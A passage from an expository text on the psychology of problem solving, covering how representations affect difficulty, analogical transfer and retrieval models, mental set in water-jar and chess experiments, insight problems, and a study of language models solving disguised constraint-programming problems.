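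Kotovsky and Kushmerick built a computer model of this explanation. Its working memory holds about five items and is likely to lose some if more are added. The rule about which globe may move initially takes up three items in the move problem and four in the change problem. The rule about where it may go, or what size it may become, takes up four items in the move problem and five in the change problem. So the second rule alone can fill the memory in the change problem, but leaves space for one more item in the move problem. Each time the model breaks a rule, it has some chance of learning to store that rule as a single item, which frees enough space to hold an image of the globes and keep track of a subgoal.

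John Anderson proposed instead, in 1990, that people start planning when it becomes worth the effort rather than when it becomes possible. The move data don't clearly rule this out. Just before the final dash, people made the right pairs of moves no more often than chance would predict, but that could be because they couldn't plan or because they didn't bother.

On either account, much of the extra time on monster problems comes from execution. The solvers had a representation that could lead to the answer, but it was slow to use. In the formula for the chance of a correct answer, *P*(correct) = *s*·*e* + (1 − *s*)·*b*, a slow but workable representation counts toward *b*, the success rate without the better one. The gain from selecting well depends on the difference between *e* and *b*, which can be large when time is limited. For example, someone with five minutes would typically solve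 the puzzle with disks and pegs but not its hardest disguised version.

### Rules built into objects

If remembering the rules makes these problems hard, objects that enforce the rules should make them easier. Zhang and Norman (1994) tested this in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks* by having 18 students each play three versions of the Tower of Hanoi in random order. All three versions had the same rules, which reversed the usual size order so that larger objects went on top of smaller ones.

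One version used oranges on plates, and students had to remember three rules. They could move only one orange at a time, take only the largest orange from a plate, and put it only on a plate where it would be the largest. The second version used rings on pegs. Nobody can remove a ring from under another, so students no longer had to remember which object they could take. The third used cups full of coffee. Putting a small cup on top of a larger one would spill the coffee, so students only had to remember to move one cup at a time.

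The more rules the objects enforced, the less time the students took and the fewer moves and errors they made. Oranges and cups differed statistically significantly on all three measures, but rings and cups did not differ significantly on any of them. All the errors broke rules that students had to remember. When Zhang and Norman asked afterwards, few students could state the rules that the cups had enforced, although they had followed them without a mistake.

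Memory may not be the whole explanation. A good strategy is to get the smallest object to its destination first, which leaves an easier problem with two objects. Students did this in 16 of 18 games with the cups, but in only 11 with the oranges and 10 with the rings. Zhang and Norman suggest that the cups made this strategy easier to discover.

A further experiment with 36 students compared nine versions of the puzzle that used position, size or colour to stand for its parts. Students were faster and made fewer errors when position represented either the disks or the pegs. Students who had to remember that red ranked above green and green above yellow did not do significantly worse than students who could see the order of the disks from their sizes, although Zhang and Norman had expected seeing the order to help. Remembering the order of three colours may be too easy to affect performance.

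The tools people use to work on a problem can also affect how hard it is. In *Thinking With a Mouse*, people who could manipulate the monster change problem directly on a display solved it in half the time it took others with paper and pencil.

### The same information at a different cost

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, used two terms from a 1978 work by Simon. Two representations are informationally equivalent if everything in each can be inferred from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, whatever is quick and easy to infer from either one is also quick and easy to infer from the other. A plain board and a coloured board are informationally equivalent, but not computationally equivalent for someone working on the domino problem.

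Larkin and Simon worked out the difference for a physics problem with three pulleys and two weights. The first weight hangs from a rope that runs over pulley A and down to the second weight. Pulley A hangs from another rope, which runs over pulley B and under pulley C to the ceiling. Pulley B hangs from the ceiling, and pulley C is attached to the second weight and helps hold it up. The task is to find how heavy the second weight is compared with the first, assuming that everything is in balance and the ropes and pulleys weigh nothing.

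If the first weight is 1, the tension in its rope is also 1, and the two sides of that rope pull pulley A down with a force of 2. This makes the tension in the second rope 2, and its two sides lift pulley C with a force of 4. The first rope also pulls the second weight up with a force of 1, so the second weight must be 4 + 1 = 5.

The physics is simple, but most readers will probably have lost track of the ropes. Larkin and Simon wrote the problem as a list of statements and found that a simple program would have to make 138 checks in total to find what it needed for each step. The first step took 25 checks, because the program had to go through the entire list to make sure that no other rope held up the first weight. The solution takes seven steps with either the list or a diagram, but in a diagram the facts needed for a step are next to each other, so the program can move from each rope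 or pulley to its neighbour with almost no searching.

These figures come from a model that searches a list in one particular way, so they don't measure how much time a diagram saves a person. A reader who made an index of the ropes would need fewer checks. Still, the calculation shows how searching a list can add work, and it fits Zhang and Norman's finding that position is an especially useful way to represent information.

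A diagram can also show things that a written description leaves out. Larkin and Simon give a geometry problem in which two lines cross a pair of parallel lines and also cross each other, and the solver has to prove that the two resulting triangles are congruent (the same shape and size). The description doesn't list the triangles' angles or sides, but anyone who draws the lines can see them and see which angles match.

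Whether a representation helps depends on what its user can do with it. A magic square is of little use to someone who has never played noughts and crosses. Larkin and Simon suggest that physics students who refuse to draw diagrams may not have learned how to make inferences from them, in which case the diagrams are of little use to them.

People may also fail to recognise that they know something relevant if a problem presents it in an unfamiliar form. Larkin and Simon compare this to reading. A person who reads Russian fluently in Cyrillic and English in the Roman alphabet will struggle with Russian written in Roman letters, despite knowing both the language and the letters. This offers one explanation of inert knowledge. People may have learned to recognise a concept's relevance only in problems that take the form their textbook used.

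### Taking the representation from the wording

People sometimes convert a problem into a better form. Everyone Larkin and Simon saw attempt the pulley problem drew a sketch. But drawing is a standard first step in physics, and few people have a similar habit for problems about monsters.

In most of these experiments, solvers seem to have used the representation they were given. According to Kotovsky and Kushmerick, this representation comes from the cover story or from the objects in front of the solver. Solution times suggest that solvers kept it. People took almost half an hour to solve the hardest version, but if they had translated it into disks and pegs, they could have solved it in about two minutes plus the time to translate it. Translating takes effort, though, and someone who has never seen the disk-and-peg version has no reason to look for it.

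Solving one version of a problem doesn't immediately help people solve another. In *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000), people practised on a move problem and then worked on change problems. The practice made no difference on the first attempt, and a benefit appeared only by the third.

School arithmetic shows a similar effect. Suppose one shopper buys 7 apples and some pears, 12 pieces of fruit in all, and another buys the same number of pears but 3 fewer apples. One can find the second shopper's total by working out the pears (12 − 7 = 5) and the apples (7 − 3 = 4) and adding them to get 9, but subtracting 3 from 12 is quicker. *Robustness of semantic encoding effects in a transfer task for multiple strategies arithmetic problems* (2023) examined problems that can be solved in two ways and found that a problem's subject matter influenced how people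 represented it. Basic training did not overcome that influence.

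## How a problem brings stored knowledge to mind

Solvers can take their representation from a problem's wording, but the problem can also remind them of an earlier one whose solution they can try to adapt. Psychologists call this analogical transfer. It requires the solver to recall the earlier problem, usually without a hint.

The standard test is a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor must destroy an inoperable stomach tumour without destroying healthy tissue. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays affect neither. One good answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they are strong enough only where they meet. About one student in ten finds this answer unaided.

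Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, wrote a story with the same solution. A general wants to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. Many roads lead to it, but all are mined so that small groups can pass safely while a large force would set off the mines. The general divides the army into small groups and sends each down a different road, so that they all reach the fortress together.

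In the fourth of their five experiments, 27 students studied three stories and wrote each one down from memory, as if in a memory test. The fortress story came second, between two stories unrelated to the tumour problem. After a short break, the students tried to solve the tumour problem. Twelve of them had an extra sentence in their instructions saying that one of the stories might give them a hint.

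Of the 12 students who were given that sentence, 11 found the solution, compared with 3 of the 15 who were not. The two groups remembered the fortress story about equally well, recalling on average 32.08 and 33.53 of its 43 statements. All 27 students recalled that the roads ran outward from the fortress like the spokes of a wheel, which is probably the most useful detail for the tumour problem. But 12 of the 15 students without the hint said afterwards that they had not thought of using the stories.

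Applied to these results, the first section's formula gives a rough selection rate. If nobody finds the solution without the story (*b* = 0), the rate is 0.20 / 0.92 ≈ 0.22. If 10% do, it is (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.92 − 0.10) ≈ 0.12. So about 12% to 22% of the students thought of using the story unprompted.

Gick and Holyoak's own estimate is lower. They think it likely that only one of the 15 students (7%) noticed the analogy and used it successfully. The other two gave partial solutions and said they had not considered the stories. This fits a baseline of 10%, which would lead us to expect one or two of the 15 to succeed without help from the story.

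These groups are too small for us to choose between 7% and 22%. With 3 successes in 15, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 48%. The evidence that the hint helps is much stronger, because a difference as large as 11 in 12 against 3 in 15 would be very unlikely if the hint did nothing.

The hint also limited students' search for an analogy to three stories, and Gick and Holyoak point out that they could have tried each in turn. The 92% therefore shows that students could use the story once they considered it, but not that they could have found it among everything else they knew.

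In the fifth experiment, students in the two main groups memorised only the fortress story. One group of 17 read it before seeing the problem. Seven of them solved the problem without a hint, six more did so after a hint, and four never did. The formula gives a selection rate of about 50%, but the difference from the fourth experiment could be due to chance.

Another 20 students worked on the tumour problem for ten minutes before they memorised the story. Having the unsolved problem in mind did not ensure that they recognised its solution. Two solved the problem before reading the story and seven more did so after reading it, but six needed the hint and five never solved it. In a control group of 10 who read an unrelated story, one student found the solution before the story and nobody did afterwards.

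### Reminders and good matches

One story about a general can't show which features of a problem bring a memory to mind. *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) used more stories. Students read 32 short stories, and about a week later they read new ones that varied in what they had in common with the originals. They wrote down any old ones that came to mind.

In one of the originals, a hunter shoots at a hawk named Karla, but his arrows have no feathers and he misses. Karla realises that he wants her feathers and gives him some, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. The new stories came in four versions. The table describes them for Karla's story and gives the average results of the second experiment for all 20 sets of stories. Separate groups of people rated "soundness", which is how well inferences from one story would hold in the other, from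 1 to 5.

| New story | Shared with the original | Students who recalled the original | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sportsman shoots at an eagle and misses. She gives him feathers and he promises not to attack eagles. | Characters, events and plot | 56% | 4.41 |
| An eagle gives a sportsman feathers in return for a promise. He later shoots her with a bolt that carries them. | Characters and events | 53% | 2.70 |
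| A country's missiles miss its neighbour. The neighbour sells it computers and it promises not to attack again. | Events and plot | 12% | 4.16 |
| A country sells its neighbour computers in return for a promise. The neighbour later attacks with missiles that the computers guide. | Events only | 9% | 2.58 |

Similar characters had a large effect on which stories students recalled, while a similar plot had almost no effect. The soundness ratings showed the opposite pattern. Across all 80 pairs of stories, the correlation between recall and rated soundness was 0.008, which is practically zero. Students mostly recalled stories with similar characters, whether or not those stories were good guides to what would happen next.

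The plot did matter in the first experiment, with 30 students at MIT. They recalled the original for 44% of the stories that shared events and plot, compared with 25% of those that shared only events. But they recalled it for 78% of the stories that shared events and characters. In a third experiment, stories with similar characters but unrelated events still brought the original to mind 17% of the time, compared with 7% for structural analogies.

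A fourth experiment tested whether the students had never taken in the plots or had forgotten them after a week. Its 27 students had to choose which of two new stories better matched one they had read, and only one of the two had the same plot. Some students saw two stories with the same kind of characters as the original. They picked the right plot 82% of the time, so they must have remembered something about how the events were connected. The others had read the same originals under the same conditions, but saw two stories with unfamiliar characters. They picked the right plot only 55% of the time, about what guessing would give.

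This rules out a simple failure to store the structure. But the students may have stored it in terms tied to hawks and hunters, which a story about missiles and computers would not match. If so, the way they first understood the story is part of the explanation.

Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, found a larger role for structure. They first showed that people can think of an analogous problem without a hint several days after studying it. Their 21 students were taking a course whose textbook explained the tumour problem. Three to seven days after discussing it in class, the students tried, in a laboratory, to work out how to repair the broken filament of an expensive light bulb with a laser. A beam strong enough to fuse the filament would break the glass. Seventeen of the 21 suggested using several weak beams from different directions,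 compared with one of 10 students whose textbook did not cover the tumour problem. Three of the four who missed the solution also failed to solve the tumour problem, so they may never have learned it.

A laser has more in common with X-rays than an army does, which probably explains much of this success. In a second experiment, Holyoak and Koh varied surface and structural similarity separately. Both affected whether students used the earlier problem spontaneously. Once students were told it was relevant, structural similarity mattered more than surface similarity.

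The task may partly explain the difference from the Karla experiments. People who are trying to solve a problem may recall a story, decide that it is useless and say nothing about it. Gentner and colleagues argue that people's solutions therefore reflect judgement as well as memory, and that people favour struct similarity when they judge. The two teams also distinguished surface from structure differently. Holyoak and Koh called a feature structural if it affected which solutions would work, such as whether a doctor has more than one source of rays. Gentner and her colleagues defined structure as the system of relations, such as one event causing another. In both sets of results, surface similarity strongly affects what comes to mind, but it remains unclear how much structure adds.

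Surface similarity can also lead solvers to the wrong method. In a 1984 experiment by Brian Ross, which Gentner and colleagues describe, students learned six principles of probability, each with its own story, such as a drunk and his keys. When the story in a test problem resembled one they had studied, students did better if the problem needed the principle taught with that story and worse if it needed a different one.

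### A two-stage model of retrieval

People are good at judging analogies but bad at recalling them. *MAC/FAC* (Forbus, Gentner and Law, 1994) offers an explanation in the form of a computer model, whose name stands for "many are called but few are chosen". Checking whether two situations have the same structure takes a lot of work, and people can't do it for everything in memory each time they meet a problem. The model therefore makes a quick, crude selection first and checks the structure of only the few candidates that are left.

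The model stores each situation as a set of statements, such as "the sun attracts the planet". The statements contain predicates, which are terms that describe a thing or relate several things, such as "hawk", "attracts" or "cause". The model also stores a list of how often each predicate occurs in the situation's statements, which Forbus and his colleagues call a content vector. In their example, the solar system's vector has a 2 for "cause", a 2 for "greater" and a 1 for "attracts", and the atom's has a 1 for each. The vector records that something attracts something, but not what attracts what.

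When a new problem arrives, the model works out its content vector and compares it with every vector in memory. It multiplies the two counts for each predicate and adds up the results, which gives the dot product. For the solar system and the atom, this is 14. Long descriptions would score highly just for being long, so the model scales every vector to the same length. To do this, it divides the dot product by the square root of each vector's sum of squares, here 24 and 17:

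14 / √(24 × 17) ≈ 0.69

The model keeps the situation with the highest score and any others within 10% of it, and drops the rest.

The second stage compares the full statements and pairs the parts of the two situations so that no part has more than one partner. If it pairs "the sun attracts the planet" with "the nucleus attracts the electron", it must also pair the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron. It ranks connected systems of relations, such as a chain of causes, above the same number of isolated matches. If part of the stored situation has no counterpart in the new one, the model can add it to the new one as a tentative inference, which is how an analogy could suggest a solution.

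A small invented example shows how the right analogue can get lost. Suppose memory contains the fortress story and a story about a doctor who photographs a patient's tumour with rays, prints the picture and files it. Each description uses seven predicates once:

| Predicates | Tumour problem | Fortress story | Photograph story |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor, patient, tumour, ray | 1 each | 0 | 1 each |
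| surrounds, destroys, prevents | 1 each | 1 each | 0 |
| general, army, fortress, divides | 0 | 1 each | 0 |
| photographs, prints, files | 0 | 0 | 1 each |

The fortress story shares three predicates with the problem and scores 3/7 ≈ 0.43. The photograph story shares four and scores 4/7 ≈ 0.57. Only stories that score at least 0.9 × 0.57 ≈ 0.51 reach the second stage, so the model passes on only the photograph story. The second stage would probably have ranked the fortress story higher, and that story could have led to the idea of dividing the rays.

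Forbus and his colleagues tested the model on nine of the Karla story sets. With 18 stories in memory, it retrieved the original for all the new stories that shared characters, events and plot with it, for 89% of those that shared only characters and events, and for 67% of those that shared only events and plot. People's retrieval rates follow the same order. In a harder test with 36 stories in memory, an average of 3.4 stories got through the first stage and 1.6 through the second. The second stage rejected most of the unrelated stories, but often accepted one with similar characters because the first stage had passed on no better match.

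The order of the rates is the main evidence for the model, because their values are far from human ones. People recalled only 12% of the analogies in the comparable experiment, though they had more stories to remember and were tested a week later. The researchers also translated the stories into predicates themselves, and the model's first stage depends heavily on which predicates they chose. If they had described both the gift of feathers and the sale of computers as "giving up a valuable possession", those stories would have scored higher. The model also always returns at least one story, whereas people often can't think of any.

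### Expertise and problem categories

If the first stage works roughly like this, people should recall more structural analogies when they describe problems in relational terms. Suppose a solver has a concept for a force that is strong enough for its target but too strong for what surrounds it, and uses that concept to describe both the tumour problem and the fortress story. In the example, the fortress story's score rises to 4/8 = 0.50. The photograph story's score falls to 4/√(8 × 7) ≈ 0.53, because the problem now contains a predicate that the story lacks. The cut-off is 0.48, so the fortress story reaches the second stage. It doesn't need to have the highest score, because the second stage can compare the two stories properly.

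In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981), Chi, Feltovich and Glaser asked physics students to sort mechanics problems into groups. Undergraduates tended to group problems that involved the same objects, such as springs or inclined planes. Advanced doctoral students grouped them by the principle that solves them, such as the conservation of energy, so a spring problem and an inclined-plane problem could end up together. This shows that the undergraduates and doctoral students represented the same text differently, although sorting problems is not the same as remembering knowledge.

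In 1988, Laura Novick gave mathematics problems to students with more and less expertise. The more expert students were more likely to recall an earlier problem with the same structure. They also often recalled misleading problems that were similar only on the surface, but they rejected these sooner than the less expert students did. Expertise therefore seems to help people both recall useful problems and reject misleading ones.

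*Preventing inert knowledge* develops the idea that people retrieve a principle more easily if they hold it as a category. Someone who has the category "convergence problem" may recognise a new case as a member, much as they would recognise a chair, without recalling a particular story about a general or a doctor. This would help explain why experts can seem to see at once what kind of problem they face. It also suggests that teaching a principle may not be enough if students don't learn to recognise instances of it.

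### Comparing two examples

People with little expertise can sometimes get a similar benefit by comparing examples. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, had students read the fortress story and another in which people put out a fire by throwing many buckets of water at it from all sides. Some students summarised each story, and others also wrote down how the two were alike. Before any hint, 47% of those who compared the stories solved the tumour problem, against 16% of those who only summarised them. After the hint, the totals rose to 68% and 74%, so comparison helped students think of the solution without a hint but did not help them apply it once they had one.

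The benefit almost disappeared in the next experiment, in which students spent half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire before they saw the tumour problem. Without a hint, 11% of those who had compared the stories solved it, and 10% of those who hadn't. After a week, the figures were 7% and 6%. Solution rates were almost as low after half an hour as after a week, which suggests that the change of setting did more harm than forgetting. The questionnaire may have led students to treat each task as separate. The result also raises the possibility that some students in the first experiment simply guessed that the stories had something to do with the problem.

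Catrambone and Holyoak eventually got students to use the solution after a week. They added a third example with the same solution, about an aquarium, and asked detailed questions about the goals, obstacles and methods in the examples, followed by model answers. They also reworded the tumour problem to say that the rays would work if they reached the tumour "all at once", which echoes the simultaneous attack on the fortress. Seventeen of 23 students then solved it before any hint. But the students had received something close to a lesson on convergence, and the problem contained a clue. The experiment doesn't show which changes mattered most.

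Comparison can also help people recall things they learned long before. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Reviving Inert Knowledge*, studied 124 management consultants on a negotiation course. The consultants read two cases about contingent contracts, agreements whose terms depend on a future event. For instance, if a supplier is confident of delivering on time but the customer has doubts, they can agree on a price that drops if the delivery is late. Half the consultants wrote about what the cases had in common, and half wrote about each case separately. All then had to think of an example of the same principle, preferably from their own experience.

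Thirty-five of the 64 consultants who compared the cases recalled a complete example of a contingent contract, compared with 21 of the 60 who studied the cases separately. Only 17% of the second group made any connection between the two cases, although the cases were on consecutive pages. The consultants had formed the memories they recalled before the course, so comparison can't have changed how they first stored them. It must have given them a better cue for retrieving them.

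Gentner and her colleagues call this late abstraction. The two-stage model predicts it, because a comparison removes details that don't match. If a solver reduces the tumour problem to "surrounds", "destroys" and "prevents", the fortress story scores 3/√(3 × 7) ≈ 0.65 and the photograph story scores zero.

Some consultants may have invented their examples instead of remembering them. To check, the researchers looked at examples from the press, whose sources they could verify. In this small subset, 80% of the comparison group's examples were structural matches, against 56% of the other group's, so invention probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Further experiments with stories the researchers supplied gave similar results.

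In another experiment, MBA students who read two cases separately did no better at recalling an example than those who read just one. Comparing cases did help, but few people seem to do it unless told to. As in Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment, the participants knew they were supposed to search their memories, so late abstraction may not help someone who doesn't realise there is anything to look for.

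### Analogies outside the laboratory

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar has argued that these experiments make people look worse at analogy than they are. Dunbar recorded meetings in molecular biology laboratories and found that scientists used analogies often. In later work with Isabelle Blanchette, participants asked for analogies to a government's budget deficit produced many that had nothing to do with politics or money and shared only the problem's structure. Dunbar called the contrast with laboratory studies "the analogical paradox". One explanation he suggested is that people in those studies have to retrieve a story that the experimenter chose and that they read without much thought, whereas in everyday life they can use anything they understand well.

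This is a fair criticism of the fortress experiments. Students who read the story for a memory test had little reason to think about its structure. A person who doesn't recall that story might still recall another useful analogy that the experimenter would not have been looking for.

However, recordings of meetings include only the analogies people thought of. If a biologist fails to notice that an old experiment would solve a new problem, the transcript won't show it. The laboratory studies can measure such failures because the experimenter knows what each participant has read. The biologists were also experts, and most of their analogies came from other work in biology, where surface and structural similarity often occur together.

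Asking people to produce an analogy also makes the task easier, since they no longer have to notice that one would be useful. They can take their time, reject poor candidates and perhaps construct an example that was not in memory. The consultants were in much the same position. Among those who studied the cases separately, 47% produced a structurally matching example, far more than the 12% of analogies that reminded students of an old story in the second Karla experiment. The two tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but Dunbar would expect a gap in this direction. Still, about half of these experienced consultants did not produce a structural match even when they were trying.

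Dunbar's evidence is therefore good reason to doubt that structural analogies are rare in general. It is weaker evidence about how often people fail to think of a particular helpful analogy stored in their memory.

### Disguised problems for language models

Language models are trained on many standard problems and their solutions, so researchers can disguise a problem and see whether a model still finds the solution. Pellegrino and Mauro (2025) did this with constraint programming in *When Words Change the Model*. In constraint programming, a person lists a problem's variables, the values they can take and the rules they must satisfy, and a program searches for values that fit. In a Sudoku, each empty cell is a variable, its possible values are 1 to 9, and no digit may appear twice in a row, column or box.

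Pellegrino and Mauro took ten problems from a well-known public collection and added Sudoku. They wrote two new versions of each problem. One changed the setting but was meant to keep the structure, and the other also added a distracting or misleading remark. Each of three language models, Claude 4, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, had one attempt at writing a constraint program for each version. The researchers judged by hand whether each program represented the right problem, and counted it as correct even if some details were wrong.

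| Correct out of 11 | Claude 4 | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| New setting | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| New setting and distracting remark | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Changing a problem's setting often did not hurt the models' performance. Sudoku became a puzzle about placing queens in different clothes on a chessboard, and all three models still solved it. GPT-4 pointed out that it was a variation of Sudoku. Another problem asks for a Latin square (a grid in which each symbol appears once in every row and column) that meets some extra algebraic conditions. The new version described drones making deliveries to different zones at different times and didn't mention a Latin square, but all three models recognised it. DeepSeek-R1 recognised a problem about placing beacons along a path as the "Golomb ruler" problem, in which the distances between all pairs of marks on a ruler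 must be different, whereas GPT-4 required only the distances between neighbouring beacons to differ.

In other cases a new setting was enough to cause a failure. The car sequencing problem is to schedule production of cars with different options, given how many of each type are needed. When the cars became knapsacks with accessories, all three models used a single total for the number of knapsacks instead of a separate number for each type. None of them had made this mistake with cars. They had probably seen the original before, since all three could complete its description when given the first half. But the new description was also less explicit, requiring only "a certain number of different knapsacks", so the models may have failed partly because they misunderstood the text.

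The distracting remarks hurt the models' performance most. In the Sudoku puzzle, an instruction to "maximise" the number of different clothes on the board led all three models to write an optimisation program, which looks for the best solution instead of any solution that follows the rules. The same thing happened when a problem about packing squares was reworded as one about designing a park, with a remark that the planners wanted to minimise unused space. The models did better when the text included an explicit mathematical description. All of them still solved a problem about musical intervals when it was reworded to be about DNA samples, with an irrelevant remark about temperature.

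Whether some of these answers count as failures depends on how one reads the new text. An optimisation program that lets Sudoku cells stay empty but maximises the number of filled ones could still have a correct Sudoku as its best solution. Another disguised problem says that a coordinator wants research teams to be as interdisciplinary as possible, which a careful human might reasonably read as a requirement. Pellegrino and Mauro acknowledge that they can't guarantee the versions are equivalent or equally difficult. The results for the new settings alone are therefore better evidence about recognising structure than the lower scores in the last row.

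These scores come from 11 problems and from models that are now well behind the best available, so they are weak evidence of how often current models fail. The instructions also told the models to use constraint programming, so they only had to recognise which variables and rules the story required. To tell whether they failed to think of the familiar problem or couldn't adapt it, one would have to give them the disguised text again with a hint such as "this is a version of car sequencing", as Gick and Holyoak did with the fortress story.

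## Getting stuck on a familiar representation, and leaving it

A useful concept may not come to mind because the solver has already thought of another one. If the first idea works, or looks as if it should, the solver has little reason to look for a second. Psychologists call this a mental set, or the Einstellung effect, from a German word for an attitude or setting.

Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with imaginary water jars. To take an example from DePaul University's *The water jar problem (Luchins, 1942)*, suppose you have jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 quarts and need exactly 100 quarts. You can fill the largest jar, pour 21 quarts from it into the first jar, and then fill the smallest jar from it twice:

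127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

The next four problems have different numbers but the same solution. The problem after those has jars of 23, 49 and 3 quarts and a target of 20. The practised method still works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but it is much easier to fill the 23-quart jar and pour off 3. In the last problem, the jars hold 28, 76 and 3 quarts and the target is 25. Here the practised method gives 42, while the easier method gives the right answer, 28 − 3 = 25.

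In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report that most of Luchins's participants kept using the long method when a shorter one also worked. Many then said that the last problem had no solution. People who saw only that problem solved it quickly, so the earlier practice had made it hard. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, found that more practice on the early problems further hindered performance.

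A familiar use for an object can have the same effect as a practised method. Duncker, who devised the tumour problem, asked people to fix small candles to a door at eye level. The materials included tacks and small cardboard boxes, and the solution was to tack the boxes to the door as shelves. All seven participants thought of this when the boxes were empty, but only three of seven did when the boxes held candles, tacks and matches. Duncker called this effect functional fixedness. Everyone knew that a box can support a candle, but people who saw the boxes as containers were less likely to think of it. Robert Adamson repeated the experiment with larger groups in 1952, and 24 of 28 people succeeded with empty boxes, compared with 12 of 29 with full ones.

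### Chess players who keep looking at the same squares

Expertise doesn't necessarily protect people from a mental set. For *Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?* (2008), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet showed strong chess players a position with two winning sequences and asked for the shorter one. The longer was a "smothered mate", a five-move pattern that every good player knows, and the shorter was a less familiar sequence of three moves. All the players soon saw the smothered mate and said they were looking for something shorter. Those who didn't find the shorter sequence then saw the same position with one piece moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked.

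| Players | Strength, in standard deviations above the average player | Found the short win with the familiar one available | Found it with the familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | Not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | Not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | Not tested | 0% |

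When the familiar win was available, International Masters did about as well as players three standard deviations weaker did when it wasn't. A player that much weaker would almost never beat an International Master in a game.

The strong players could find and carry out the short win in the second position, so their failure in the first was one of selection. Having already studied the position does not explain their later success, because an equally strong group who saw only the second position found the win faster, in 37 seconds on average compared with 78 for those who had struggled with the first.

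In *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), the same researchers recorded the eye movements of new groups of Candidate Masters to find out what was going wrong. Players whose position allowed the smothered mate said they were searching for an alternative, but they kept looking at the squares and pieces involved in that mate and spent little time on those needed for the shorter win. Players whose position did not allow the smothered mate initially looked at relevant and irrelevant squares equally, then focused on the relevant ones shortly before they announced the solution.

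Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the first idea directs attention to whatever fits it, so that idea seems right and the alternatives go unnoticed. The eye movements are consistent with this explanation, but they alone can't show whether looking at the wrong squares caused the failure or resulted from having no other idea.

The effect is weaker when the first idea is clearly bad. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, included positions where the familiar move was a blunder. All the experts and most of the novices avoided the move and gradually looked away from it. A first idea that works but isn't the best may therefore be harder to abandon than one that fails. Luchins's last problem is a partial exception, since many people gave up on it without trying anything simpler.

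### Changing the representation

In 1992 the psychologist Stellan Ohlsson proposed that people reach an impasse when their representation of a problem doesn't bring the necessary knowledge to mind. They get out of it by changing the representation in one of three ways, any of which can bring that knowledge to mind. They may relax a constraint they had imposed without noticing, such as the assumption that a solution must use all three jars. They may re-encode an element, for example by seeing a box as a shelf. Or they may elaborate the problem by adding information they had overlooked, such as the colours of the squares on the mutilated chessboard.

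Knoblich, Ohlsson, Haider and Rhenius tested part of this theory in *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving* (1999). They laid out false equations in Roman numerals made of matchsticks and asked people to correct each one by moving a single stick. Three of the problems were like these:

| False equation | Corrected equation | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| IV = III + III | VI = III + III | A stick moves from one side of the V to the other |
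| XI = III + III | VI = III + III | One stick of the X moves to make a V |
| III = III + III | III = III = III | The upright stick of the plus sign becomes part of an equals sign |

The first is easy because we are used to changing the numbers in a sum. The second has the same corrected equation, but the solver has to see the X as two sticks rather than a single symbol. In the third, the solver has to give up the assumptions that only numbers can change and that an equation has one equals sign. The theory predicted which types would be harder and which kinds of practice would help with later problems, and the results of four experiments fitted both sets of predictions.

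Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon measured how long people took to see that 31 dominoes can't cover the mutilated chessboard (*In Search of Insight*, 1990). The boards differed in how noticeable they made the two kinds of square. Some people had a blank grid, some had a coloured board, and others had squares labelled either "black" and "pink" or "bread" and "butter". People were slowest with the blank grid and fastest with "bread" and "butter". Chessboards always have two colours, so a solver can easily dismiss them as decoration, whereas "bread" and "butter" have no obvious reason to be on a chessboard except as a pair. Without such a cue, the problem can be extremely hard. One graduate student in chemical engineering worked on it for 18 hours and filled 61 pages of a notebook without finding the proof.

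Kaplan and Simon also found that successful solvers paid attention to what stayed the same in their failed attempts. If the last two uncovered squares always have the same colour, colour is worth thinking about. Someone who is stuck can use this advice without knowing which concept they are missing.

### Is insight just search?

Kaplan and Simon describe insight as a fairly ordinary process in which people search for a good representation much as they search for a good move, using cues, hints and rules of thumb. Others go further and argue that many famous insight problems don't depend mainly on a change of representation.

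Their best-known example is the nine-dot problem, in which the solver has to connect a square of nine dots with four straight lines without lifting the pen. The lines have to extend beyond the square, and the traditional explanation of the difficulty is that people assume they must stay inside it. But when Weisberg and Alba (1981) told people to go outside the square, most still failed. MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle (2001) proposed that the difficulty comes from ordinary search, in which people choose lines that cover as many dots as possible and look for another approach only when they foresee that they will run out of lines. Someone who plans only one or two lines ahead realizes late that the lines will run out.

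In terms of selection and execution, the hint removes one obstacle, but the success rate stays low, so much of the difficulty must come later. The first obstacle is still real, because a person who never draws outside the square can't solve the problem. In the chess positions, by contrast, nearly all the difficulty disappears once the familiar solution is removed.

The matchstick results don't clearly settle the matter either. A solver who searched through possible changes in order of familiarity, trying numbers before operators, would also find the third equation harder than the first. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether to say that a solver who turns to a neglected kind of option has changed representation. Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe found in 1987 that people's sense of getting closer to a solution rose steadily on algebra problems but hardly at all on insight problems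 until they were nearly done. That suggests that solvers can't easily monitor their progress on insight problems, but not that the underlying process is sudden.

### Familiar scenes and altered riddles

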